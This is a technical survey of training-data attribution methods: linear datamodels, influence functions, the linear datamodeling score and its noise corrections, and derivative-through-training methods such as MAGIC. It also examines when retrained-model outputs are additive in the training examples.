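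### Linear weights and derivatives

Influence functions estimate the same effects from derivatives at the full training set. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, worked out how these derivatives relate to fitted weights. They let each training unit's weight in the loss vary continuously, where 1 means the unit is fully present and 0 means it is absent. Their units are usually whole training tasks, but the algebra is the same for single examples.

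Let gᵢ be the first derivative of the outcome with respect to the weight of unit i, and Hᵢⱼ the second derivative with respect to the weights of i and j, both with everything present. For random subsets with inclusion probability p, the fitted linear weight is approximately

θᵢ ≈ gᵢ − (1 − p) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ + ½(1 − 2p) Hᵢᵢ

The second and third terms are biases from curvature. They are easier to interpret after moving unit i's own curvature into the first part:

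θᵢ ≈ (gᵢ − ½Hᵢᵢ) − (1 − p) × (the sum of Hᵢⱼ over all other units j)

The first bracket is the effect, to second order, of removing unit i alone from the full set. The rest is unit i's interaction with every other unit, multiplied by the share of the data that random subsets leave out. For the duplicates, removing A alone has no effect and its interaction with B is −4, so the formula gives a weight of 4(1 − p), the exact least-squares answer.

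If all the second derivatives are close to zero, linear weights, influence functions and leave-one-out retraining agree. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a small two-class problem in which the outcome was nearly linear. Leave-one-out effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the fitted weights and 0.97 with influence functions.

The approximation also requires small third derivatives, and this requirement gets stricter as the number of units K grows. The error bound contains the largest third derivative multiplied by K^(3/2)/p. K^(3/2) is about 32 for ten training tasks and about 11 million for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The result is therefore much more informative when the units are a few large training groups than when each image has its own weight.

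Another of their experiments suggests that the training procedure affects how well linear models predict retrained outputs. They trained a small transformer to compute the remainder when a² + b² + ab is divided by 97. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the curvature of the training loss kept rising, and the rank correlation between linear predictions and retrained outputs eventually fell to 0.01. With two training methods that limit curvature, the correlation stayed roughly steady. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the experiment measured curvature with respect to the network's parameters, while the formula concerns curvature with respect to the weights of the data. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the linear datamodel with a kernel model that can represent interactions.

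Weights that change with the subset fraction are a sign of interactions, but constant weights don't rule them out. Heidari and colleagues, whose main interest is multi-step reasoning that needs several facts at once, point out that interactions can cancel and leave an example's average effect the same at every p. An extreme case is

f = (z_A − z_C)(z_B − z_D)

For any value of p, adding A has an average effect of zero, because B and D are equally likely to be present. The same is true of the other three, so all four linear weights are zero, even though f consists only of interactions.

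### Linear in the parameters, non-linear in the data

In some very wide networks, and some fine-tuned ones, the parameters change so little during training that the output is nearly a linear function of them. Such a *linearised network* does not necessarily have an additive subset function. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, derived the effect of removing training data from these networks. Calculating it requires solving a system of equations whose matrix depends on the remaining examples, so the effect of removing one example depends on which others have been removed.

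The same thing happens in a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model predicts the same number θ for every input, every training label is 1, and training minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of θ². With k examples the prediction is k/(k + 1), which is 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first example adds 0.5 to the prediction and the third adds only 0.08.

Over random halves of the data, though, this model is nearly additive once there are enough examples. Fixed weights explain 76 per cent of the variance if the full set has ten examples, and more than 99 per cent if it has a thousand. In the larger set, most random halves contain between about 470 and 530 examples, where the curve is almost straight. This explains linearity better than noise stability does, because it concerns the variation between subsets and not the mean. The explanation requires the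 output to change smoothly. If the output instead jumps once half the group is included, the share of variance that fixed weights explain over random halves falls towards 2/π, or about 64 per cent, as the group grows. The explanation also wouldn't apply to a target that depends on only a few training images.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, put rates on this kind of approximation for models with convex losses, which have no separate local minima. They compared influence functions, which are additive, with the *Newton step*, a more accurate estimate that recalculates the curvature for the examples left after each removal and so isn't additive. Their main example is logistic regression with n training examples and d normally distributed features. If k examples are removed at random, the two estimates of the new parameters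 differ by about

(k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n²

up to logarithmic factors. The parameters themselves move by about √(kd)/n, so the relative difference is roughly (k + d)/n. With a million examples, 100 features and 100 removals, that is about 0.02 per cent.

The theorem assumes that k and d are both much smaller than √n, which is 224 for CIFAR-10. The networks in the original experiments have far more parameters than that, and training on a random half of the data leaves out 25,000 images. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar rates for larger random removals and think their results may offer some insight into deeper models, but they haven't proved either.

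The expansion and the residual formula hold unchanged for language models and regression networks, since they require only random subsets and an output averaged over runs. The size of the residual depends on the model and the target, above all on how many examples affect the target and how smoothly their combined effect levels off. It also depends on whether the chosen output saturates, as a probability does, and on the subset fraction. Fixed weights that explain two thirds of the variance at a subset fraction of one half can explain almost none of it at nine tenths.

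## What a correlation with retrained models does and does not show

Theory doesn't settle how large the interactions are for a given kind of model, so researchers retrain models on subsets of the data and compare the outputs with additive predictions. Most summarise the comparison with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK*. The LDS measures how well a particular set of attribution scores predicts the outputs of retrained models. It doesn't directly measure whether the subset function is additive, and a low score can have several causes.

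### How the score works

Take a target example, a list of attribution scores τ₁, …, τₙ for it, and M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training set. Let g(S) be the additive prediction for S, and f̄(S) the average output on the target of R models trained on S. Then

LDS = Spearman correlation between f̄(S₁), …, f̄(S_M) and g(S₁), …, g(S_M)

A method's overall LDS is the average of this figure over many target examples. The usual protocol comes from the same paper:

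1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with half of the training set.
2. Train five models on each subset, or 500 in all.
3. For each of 2,000 target examples, average the five outputs per subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these averages and the additive predictions across the 100 subsets, then average over the targets.

The same 500 models are used for every target, so an unlucky draw of subsets can affect all 2,000 correlations. Park and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the subsets.

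### Pooling the targets

The LDS takes the correlation separately for each target example. Pooling all the targets into one correlation can give a far more flattering number. Suppose, with invented figures, that average margins differ between images with a standard deviation of 4, while the margin of any one image varies between training subsets with a standard deviation of only 0.5. A predictor that knows each image's average and nothing about the training subset then has a pooled Pearson correlation of

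4 / √(4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.992

Knowing something about the subsets can hardly raise this any further:

| Correlation within each image | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 |

The correlation above 0.99 in the original CIFAR-10 experiments was pooled across images. The real margins may be spread differently from the invented ones, but a pooled correlation of 0.99 is compatible with almost any quality of fit within an image, so it can't be the standard for judging other kinds of model.

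### A ceiling for every additive method

Let g\* be the best linear datamodel, meaning the least-squares fit to the subset function f for the kind of subsets in the test. Its errors are uncorrelated with the presence of any training example, because otherwise a change in that example's weight would improve the fit. They are therefore uncorrelated with every sum of fixed scores. For any additive prediction g, it follows that the Pearson correlation splits into two factors:

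corr(g, f) = corr(g, g\*) × corr(g\*, f)

The factor corr(g\*, f) depends only on the subset function, and its square is the share of the variance between subsets that the best fixed weights explain. The factor corr(g, g\*) measures how well a method has found those weights. When all the subsets have the same size, it equals the correlation between the method's n weights and the best n weights. Because corr(g, g\*) can't exceed 1, no additive method can correlate with f more strongly than the best linear fit does.

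Both factors affect the correlation in the earlier training set, which has duplicates A and B and a separate example C. Over the eight subsets, predictions from the best weights (2, 2 and 1) have a correlation of 0.83 with the outputs. Predictions from the leave-one-out scores (0, 0 and 1) have a correlation of 0.33 with those best predictions, and therefore 0.33 × 0.83 ≈ 0.28 with the outputs. The interaction between A and B lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.83, and the badly chosen weights lower it further to 0.28. Someone who saw only the 0.28 might attribute the whole drop to the interaction.

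A high correlation is evidence that the outcome of retraining is close to linear in the training data, but a low correlation does not show whether it is. If the correlation is 0.9, fixed weights explain at least 81 per cent of the variance between subsets. If it is 0.4, we know only that they explain at least 16 per cent. The function could have strong interactions, or it could equally be perfectly additive with mediocre attribution scores.

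Finding out whether a good linear fit exists requires an estimate of the ceiling. One option is the score of weights fitted by regression to many retrained models, which Park and colleagues call an "oracle" for the LDS. This score is close to the ceiling only if the regression uses enough models. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-10, weights fitted to 5,000 networks scored 0.199, less than the 0.271 that their own method reached with 20. A regression score is therefore another lower bound on the ceiling until adding more models stops improving it. When the training set consists of a few large groups, one can instead retrain on every combination of groups and calculate the best fit directly, as Heidari and colleagues did with eight groups. For large training sets, the estimate from noise stability is an alternative, provided that it leaves out the squared mean.

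The ceiling also depends on what the experimenters choose to measure. In *TRAK*, Park and colleagues point out that every attribution method is limited when the model's output isn't close to linear in the training examples. When they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether a sentence answers a question, they removed the last tanh function before the classifier. Because tanh flattens out at both ends, removing it kept the outputs from saturating and raised the LDS. The change is reasonable for testing attribution methods, but as evidence about linearity, the resulting scores apply to a model altered to be easier to predict additively.

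### Interactions that an additive score cannot reward

Summing fixed scores also discards information that a non-additive predictor can use. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four training groups, in which a model succeeds only if its data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of ¼, so the additive prediction for any two groups is ½. Four of the six possible pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS on these six pairs is undefined because the prediction is the same for all of them, even though every Shapley value is correct. No other fixed weights could explain any of the variance in the six outcomes either.

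They found a milder version of the same effect in retrained models. On a reasoning task with eight training groups, the predictions of a kernel model that can represent interactions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the outputs of retrained models. When they replaced those predictions with sums of the kernel model's own Shapley values, the correlation fell to 0.39, close to the 0.34 of a linear datamodel. This kind of comparison helps diagnose a low score. Retraining noise can't explain why the linear datamodel did badly, because the kernel model predicted the same noisy outputs much better.

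### Order and size

The LDS uses ranks, whereas the ceiling applies to Pearson correlation. In practice the two measures are usually close. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, then

Spearman correlation = (6/π) × arcsin(Pearson correlation / 2)

and Vary and colleagues found a difference of at most about 0.02 across 220 combinations of dataset, method and amount of averaging.

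A rank correlation can still miss an interaction if the outputs are an increasing but curved function of the summed scores. In the earlier example with log-odds, the four possible subsets of the two training examples gave probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. Equal positive scores for the two examples rank these subsets correctly, so the rank correlation is 1 even though the examples interact in probability. The Pearson correlation is 0.93.

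Neither measure captures the overall size of the effects. Multiplying every attribution score by 100 changes no ranks or correlations, so a method with a perfect LDS could still be wrong about whether deleting a thousand examples will shift a margin by 0.1 or by 10. Someone who wants to delete data needs to know how large the shift will be. Predictions of its size can be checked with the slope of a line fitted to actual against predicted outputs, which should be 1, and the squared error as a share of the variance between subsets.

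### What retraining noise does to the score

Retraining noise doesn't change how outputs and predictions vary together, but it adds to the variance of the outputs and so lowers the correlation. Vary and colleagues apply a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance across runs on the same subset divided by the variance of the mean output across subsets. The "true" correlation is the correlation with the mean output.

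They estimated λ for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, for BERT on the question-answering task QNLI, and for GPT-2, a small text generator, on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2. The median values over the target examples imply that the true correlation shrinks by these factors:

| | Median λ | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
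| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Suppose a method's predictions had a true correlation of 0.6 with the mean outputs of retrained models in each experiment. With one run per subset, the method would score about 0.29 on CIFAR-10, 0.55 on QNLI and 0.51 on WikiText-2. Even with the usual five runs, it would score 0.46, 0.59 and 0.58. A reader who compared these scores directly would conclude that language models are more nearly additive than image classifiers, although the method predicts the mean outputs equally well in all three experiments.

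Part of the difference in noise probably comes from the starting parameters, which were random for the CIFAR-10 networks and pretrained for the language models. For GPT-2, the random seed changed only the order of the data and the dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A language model trained from scratch could have a very different λ. The measured outputs also differed, since the image classifiers and BERT were scored on margins and GPT-2 on its loss.

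The formula also helps explain why the correlation within individual images averaged only 0.32 in the original experiments, where it was apparently measured against single networks. With a λ of 3.43, even a perfect forecast would reach only 0.48. Dividing 0.32 by 0.48 gives a correlation of about 0.67 with the mean margin, so the fitted weights explained roughly 45 per cent of its variance between subsets. The calculation is rough, because it uses a median λ from separate training runs with a slightly different margin and treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. It still suggests that the fit within a typical image was fairly good, though well below the pooled figure. The other 55 per cent of the variance is some mixture of interactions and errors in the weights.

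### Correcting for noise

Training more models on each subset reduces the problem at a high price. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it:

1. Train at least two models on each subset, with independent seeds.
2. Calculate the variance between runs within each subset, and average it over the subsets.
3. Divide this by R and subtract the result from the variance of the averaged outputs. What remains estimates the variance of the mean outputs.
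4. Use that smaller variance when calculating the correlation.

Suppose the mean outputs have a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 3.43, and each subset has two runs. The averaged outputs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2, or about 2.7, and a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.36. Subtracting the noise term, 3.43/2, from the variance brings it back to 1 and the correlation back to 0.6.

With a fixed budget of N training runs, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2). With plain averaging, the error shrinks at best in proportion to N^(−1/3), because each repeat run on an old subset uses a run that could have trained on a new one. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs with the correction and eight times as many without it. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two runs per subset removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 runs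 per subset.

The correction becomes unreliable if a target's output barely depends on the training subset, because the estimated variance of the mean outputs can then be close to zero or negative. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues kept the corrected variance to at least a quarter of the uncorrected variance. This limit can leave some of the bias in place when λ/R is above 3.

Attribution scores are also noisy, since many methods compute them from a model trained from a random initialisation. Averaging the scores from E such models has the same effect as averaging outputs, with the method's noise ratio in place of λ. A method can therefore have a low LDS, and miss weights that exist, just because its scores came from a single model.

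### Too few subsets

The rank correlation calculated from a limited number of subsets is also too low on average. With m subsets, the bias is

3(τ − ρ)/(m + 1)

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that the prediction puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. For normally distributed data with a ρ of 0.5, τ is about 0.35. The bias is then −0.005 with 100 subsets, −0.04 with ten and −0.09 with four.

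This hardly matters under the usual protocol, but it does when training is so expensive that researchers can afford only a handful of subsets. Averaging over thousands of targets doesn't help, because the error has the same direction for all of them. Vary and colleagues remove it by using

((m + 1)ρ̂ − 3τ̂)/(m − 2)

with ρ̂ and τ̂ calculated from the sample. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it.

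That accuracy applies to the average over 2,000 targets. For a single target, a correlation based on 100 subsets has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true value is near zero. An experiment can therefore estimate a method's average score quite precisely without showing which targets have nearly additive subset functions.

### Three ways of changing the training set

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists the LDS as one of three standard tests. The others are leave-one-out correlation, which compares scores with the effects of single removals, and brittleness, which measures how few well-chosen removals are enough to change a prediction. These tests can give opposite results. With the duplicates A and B, leave-one-out scores correctly predict the effect of any single removal but fail when both duplicates are removed, while the fitted weights do the reverse.

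Random halves of the training data test how well the scores add up when much of the data is missing. A quarter of random halves lack both members of a given pair, so they expose interactions within very small groups, but they almost never leave out all of a larger group. The correlation also describes models trained on half the data. In *TRAK*, scores computed for half-subsets still predicted the outputs of models trained on three quarters of a two-class version of CIFAR-10, though somewhat less accurately.

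Removing one example at a time from the full training set tests a method's estimate of each example's effect. It doesn't test whether the effects are additive, because it never removes two examples together. The effects are also tiny compared with the noise. If all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had effects of the same size on a target, half positive and half negative, then at a λ of 3.43 it would take about 86,000 runs with an image and another 86,000 without it to bring the standard error of the difference down to the size of the effect. Real effects vary in size, so the strongest are easier to detect.

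A leave-one-out correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence against a method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a correlation near zero for a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete, but when they averaged over very many runs, the mean outputs shifted as their method predicted. *LoRIF* reduces the noise by pairing the runs. The model trained on all the data and the model trained without one example start from the same parameters and train on the same batches in the same order, except that one batch has seven examples instead of eight.

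When the effect of removing a single record is too small to measure, researchers remove groups of records instead. *RL-IF* (2026), which studies agents that learn from their own recent behaviour, uses 100 random groups of 4,096 records, with 32 training runs for each group. It predicts a group's effect by adding up the scores of its records. The paper acknowledges that this test assumes effects are approximately additive, so a poor result could mean either that the scores are inaccurate or that the effects don't add up this way.

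Removing deliberately chosen examples is the test closest to how people want to use attribution, but the results depend heavily on how the examples are chosen. If the method under test picks the examples it scores highest, it will tend to pick those whose effects it has overestimated, and its predictions will look too large. Brittleness tests need only a good ranking. A more demanding test selects groups without using the method's own scores, then compares the sum of the predicted effects with the measured change. Ilyas and colleagues did this in part by including groups chosen by three other methods. Heidari and colleagues went further in their reasoning task by removing every training group that taught one required fact, a case where redundancy should make additive predictions fail. Such tests also need a separate correlation for each target and group size, because pooling targets or combining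 large and small removals makes a method look more accurate than it is.

### What a convincing test would report

For a new kind of model, the following results would go a long way towards showing whether fixed weights predict retraining:

- the output measured, the share of the data kept, and any change to the model that makes its output easier to predict additively
- the accuracy of regression-fitted weights on new subsets that played no part in fitting or tuning, and whether it is still rising as the number of training runs grows
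- the scores of cheaper methods on the same subsets
- the variance between runs on the same data, with correlations before and after correcting for it
- results within each target example, including the worst ones, with the share of variance explained and the slope of actual against predicted outputs
- forecasts for at least one other subset fraction, and for the removal of whole groups of similar examples from the full training set

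## Removing one example or a few, and predicting the effect from derivatives

Influence functions replace the many training runs of leave-one-out retraining with a calculation on one trained model. They come from 1970s statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into machine learning.

### From a small change of weight to a removal

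Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise J(θ), the average loss over n training examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ). The slope at the new minimum θ(ε) is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, and it describes how the loss curves around the minimum. Removing z altogether means setting ε to −1/n. By the chain rule, the loss on the target example should then change by about

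(1/n) ∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

These numbers are attribution scores, and adding them up gives an additive prediction for the removal of a group.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the slope is zero. It also assumes that the Hessian is invertible, which Koh and Liang guarantee by requiring a strictly convex loss, with a single minimum. Finally, it assumes that the removal is small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate.

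The last assumption can fail even when the other two hold exactly. For example, the earlier one-parameter model predicts k/(k + 1) after training on k examples labelled 1, and the derivative of this prediction with respect to one example's weight is 1/(k + 1)². With 100 examples, the influence function estimates the effect of removing one to within 1 per cent. For removing 50, it estimates a drop of 0.0049, about half the actual drop of 0.0097.

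### Tests against leave-one-out retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression, which meets the assumptions. They picked one misclassified image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on it. They retrained without each one in turn, and the changes in loss closely matched the predictions. They then tried a small convolutional network and its 100 most influential images. This time they continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps without the removed image, rather than starting again from random ones.

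That network had only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on larger ones. For each network they took two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed each target's 40 most influential training images one at a time and continued training for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. These are the rank correlations between predicted and measured effects for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters:

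| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each correlation comes from one target and 40 removals, so its standard error is about 0.16 when the true correlation is near zero, and differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The decline from the smallest networks to the largest is clearer. The effect of weight decay is unclear. On a tiny network for which Basu and colleagues could compute the Hessian exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. But on CIFAR-10's highest-loss image, the correlations for VGG13 and ResNet-18 were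 higher without weight decay, at 0.73 and 0.69.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and two test images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the measured effects were doubtful. For each removal, Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes through the data. When they did the same with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. Extra training alone could therefore hide the effect of removing one image among 1.2 million, so they suggested removing groups of images instead.

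In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) thought the cause of the failures was still unclear and re-examined the procedures researchers use to validate the scores. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) attributed part of the problem to the measured effects, which vary with the initial parameters and batch composition.

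### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. *Warm-start gap.* Retraining from random parameters can lead to a different minimum from the one that continued training reaches.
2. *Proximity gap.* A neural network's Hessian often has no inverse, so researchers add a constant to its diagonal ("damping"). This has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the trained parameters.
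3. *Non-convergence gap.* If training stopped before reaching a minimum, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.
4. *Linearisation error.* The straight line departs from the true curve.
5. *Solver error.* The product with the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

They measured each part on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch on every task, and the last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. So the calculation was fairly accurate, but it estimated something other than the result of retraining.

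Bae and colleagues call that other quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It is the change in the trained model when it is adjusted to raise the loss on the removed example, with penalties for changing the parameters and the model's other predictions. For one multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network), influence functions had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with this quantity and 0.03 with leave-one-out retraining. For logistic regression, their correlation with retraining was 0.999.

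*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same interpretation, because the Hessian of a large network can be singular and developers seldom train language models to convergence. Bae and colleagues argue that the scores still help to find influential or mislabelled examples. But agreement with the proximal response does not help to predict how retrained models will behave.

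Basu and colleagues found similar correlations whether they continued training or retrained from scratch, but Bae and colleagues list the difference between the two procedures among the main causes of the mismatch. Both results could be right for the networks tested, because networks differ in how far retraining from scratch moves them from the old solution. These were all leave-one-out tests, so the poor correlations are weak evidence for or against additivity.

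### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, treats training as a deterministic calculation and differentiates the result with respect to each training example's weight. To make training deterministic, they fix the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. The method does not require reaching a minimum of the loss or computing an inverse Hessian.

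Write sₜ for the state of training at step t, meaning the parameters and anything else the optimiser stores. Each example i has a weight wᵢ, normally 1, that multiplies its loss. One step of training is then

sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, gₜ), where gₜ = Σ wᵢ∇ℓ(zᵢ; sₜ)

with the sum running over the examples in that step's batch. The calculation proceeds as follows:

1. Train once with every weight equal to 1.
2. Compute how the target's loss depends on the final state.
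3. Go back one step. For each example in that step's batch, compute how a change in its weight would have altered the target's loss through that step, and add the result to the example's score.
4. Compute how the target's loss depends on the state before that step.
5. Repeat the last two operations back to the start of training.

An example's final score is the exact derivative of the target's loss with respect to that example's weight, including the indirect effects of each early update on all later ones. Subtracting the removed examples' scores from the original loss predicts the loss after retraining without them. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the REPLAY algorithm keeps about log T of the T states and recomputes the others as needed. This brings the total to roughly T + T log T training steps. SOURCE, an earlier method, approximates the same derivative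 with less computation.

In practice, the backward calculation takes three to five times as much compute as a training run, and it must be repeated for each target example. Scoring all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would therefore take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs.

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same when the weights change a little. Ilyas and Engstrom call training with this property *smooth*, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. They therefore changed some details, such as adding a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimiser. Another remedy is to treat the model after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the examples' effects during those steps.

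In 2025 Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that the derivative through training converges to the older formula, the influence function, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. This holds if training runs long enough with suitably shrinking steps and settles in a local minimum, even if the loss is not convex. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The proof does not cover networks that stop training earlier, which fits with the non-convergence gap that Bae and colleagues found.

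### Scores for small removals

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random fractions of the data, retrained with the same seed, and computed the LDS on the target's loss. They tested three models:

- a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 50 target images
- GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4,608 passages from WikiText, with 50 target passages
- Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 270,000 examples of instructions and answers, with 32 multiple-choice questions as targets

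For Gemma, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, later computed MAGIC scores for many more targets. They used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds and a 92-million-parameter GPT-2-style model with four seeds. They fine-tuned the language model on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and measured its loss on the one token that followed each held-out passage. For each removal fraction, they tested the forecasts on 300 retrained models.

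| Model | Experiment | Targets | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, from scratch | Ilyas and Engstrom | 50 | 0.96 | – |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | Ilyas and Engstrom | 32 | 0.97 | – |
| ResNet-9, from scratch | Chen and colleagues | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-style, fine-tuned | Chen and colleagues | 500 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Ilyas and Engstrom plot the remaining scores without giving exact figures. The score for GPT-2 was also close to 1 when they removed little data, and the predictions became less accurate as they removed more, up to 20 per cent of the data. They also tried methods that need less compute, including TRAK. The best of these reached only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and none beat random guessing on Gemma. In the examples they plot, MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss.

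These scores are easier to interpret than most because the fixed seed eliminates retraining noise. A correlation of 0.995 means that fixed weights explain about 99 per cent of the variance in the fine-tuned model's loss between subsets, which is strong evidence that a good linear fit exists for removals of this size and that MAGIC finds it. For ResNet-9 with 5 per cent removed, a correlation of 0.78 means that fixed weights explain about 60 per cent of the variance. The rest can't be noise, so it must come from interactions or from weights that no longer suit removals of that size.

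The gap between language models and image classifiers is again hard to interpret, because only the language models started from pretrained parameters. Chen and colleagues warn that their two experiments also differ in dataset and optimiser. Fine-tuning may change a model too little for curvature to matter.

Their own method, SPELL, scores many targets with less computation. Because differentiation is linear, one backward calculation can return the scores for any weighted mixture of targets. SPELL measures a limited number of mixtures and reconstructs each target's scores from them, using one extra forward calculation per mixture. With 50 mixtures for 500 targets and 1 per cent of the data removed, its predictions reached 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on TinyStories. With 100 mixtures, they reached 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on TinyStories. Predictions from the full scores had reached 0.995 on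 the same retrained TinyStories models, so the entire drop came from SPELL's poor estimates of those scores.

### Why small removals are the easier case

Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range. A near-perfect score with 1 per cent of the data removed therefore shows that training responds smoothly to the weights of its examples. This is a real finding about neural networks, but it doesn't establish that the predictions would stay accurate with half the data removed. MAGIC can also predict losses very well when changes are small, even though margins generally suit additive predictions better, because the loss is then nearly a linear function of the margin.

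The training set with duplicates A and B, worth 4 units together, and a separate example C, worth 1, shows how much the fraction can matter. At the full set, the derivatives give A and B weights of 0 and C a weight of 1. Suppose that each example drops out independently:

| Chance of removal | Both duplicates missing | Correlation with derivative weights | Correlation with best fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
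| 1% | 1 subset in 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 1 in 400 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1 in 25 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 1 in 4 | 0.28 | 0.83 |

The subset function is the same in every row. When few examples are removed, the duplicates are rarely removed together, so their interaction barely affects the score. When half the data is removed, the interaction dominates, and the derivative weights fail even though some fixed weights would do three times as well.

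In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the gap between fitted weights and derivatives also grows with the share of data left out. That share is 50 times as large when a random half is left out as when 1 per cent is.

Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as "in some sense optimal among linear predictors" and attribute its less accurate predictions at larger removal fractions to curvature. The scores support their view for very small removals. When 20 per cent of the training data is removed, different fixed weights might predict better, but they did not fit any to check. MAGIC's success therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the original result on random halves of CIFAR-10, which concerned weights fitted to those halves.

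### One run and the average over runs

MAGIC also differs from fitted datamodels in that it predicts the effect on a particular training run rather than the average effect over runs. If example A raises the target's output by 3 in half of all training runs and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its effect in a particular run is 3 or −2, while its average effect is 0.5. Someone who wants to know why an existing model behaves as it does needs the effect in that model's run, while someone choosing data for a model that doesn't exist yet needs the average.

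Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect forecasts for many individual seeds would give a perfect forecast of the mean, but that a forecast of the mean can't be turned back into forecasts for individual runs. Similarly, if every run's subset function is additive, so is their average, with averaged weights. But the average can be additive even when the individual runs are not, because an interaction that is positive in some runs and negative in others may cancel out. A high score on single runs therefore meets a demanding standard at the removal fraction tested. Using single-run forecasts to predict the average, however, takes a separate backward calculation for every seed.

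With the seed fixed, Chen and colleagues remove an example by setting its weight to zero, so its batch is one example short and all later batches are unchanged. A developer who deletes the example and retrains would normally get a new random order as well.

Recent work tries to predict the whole distribution of retrained models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues train a number of models, differentiate through each run, and shift each model's output by its own predicted change. The shifted outputs approximate what a set of retrained models would produce. On the concrete data, the shifted outputs were closer than the original ones to those of retrained models, both in their mean and in a measure of distance between distributions. On MNIST, the same approach, with influence functions in place of the full derivative, identified images whose removal reduced the spread between runs, and retraining confirmed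 this. These images were different from the ones that most affected the mean.

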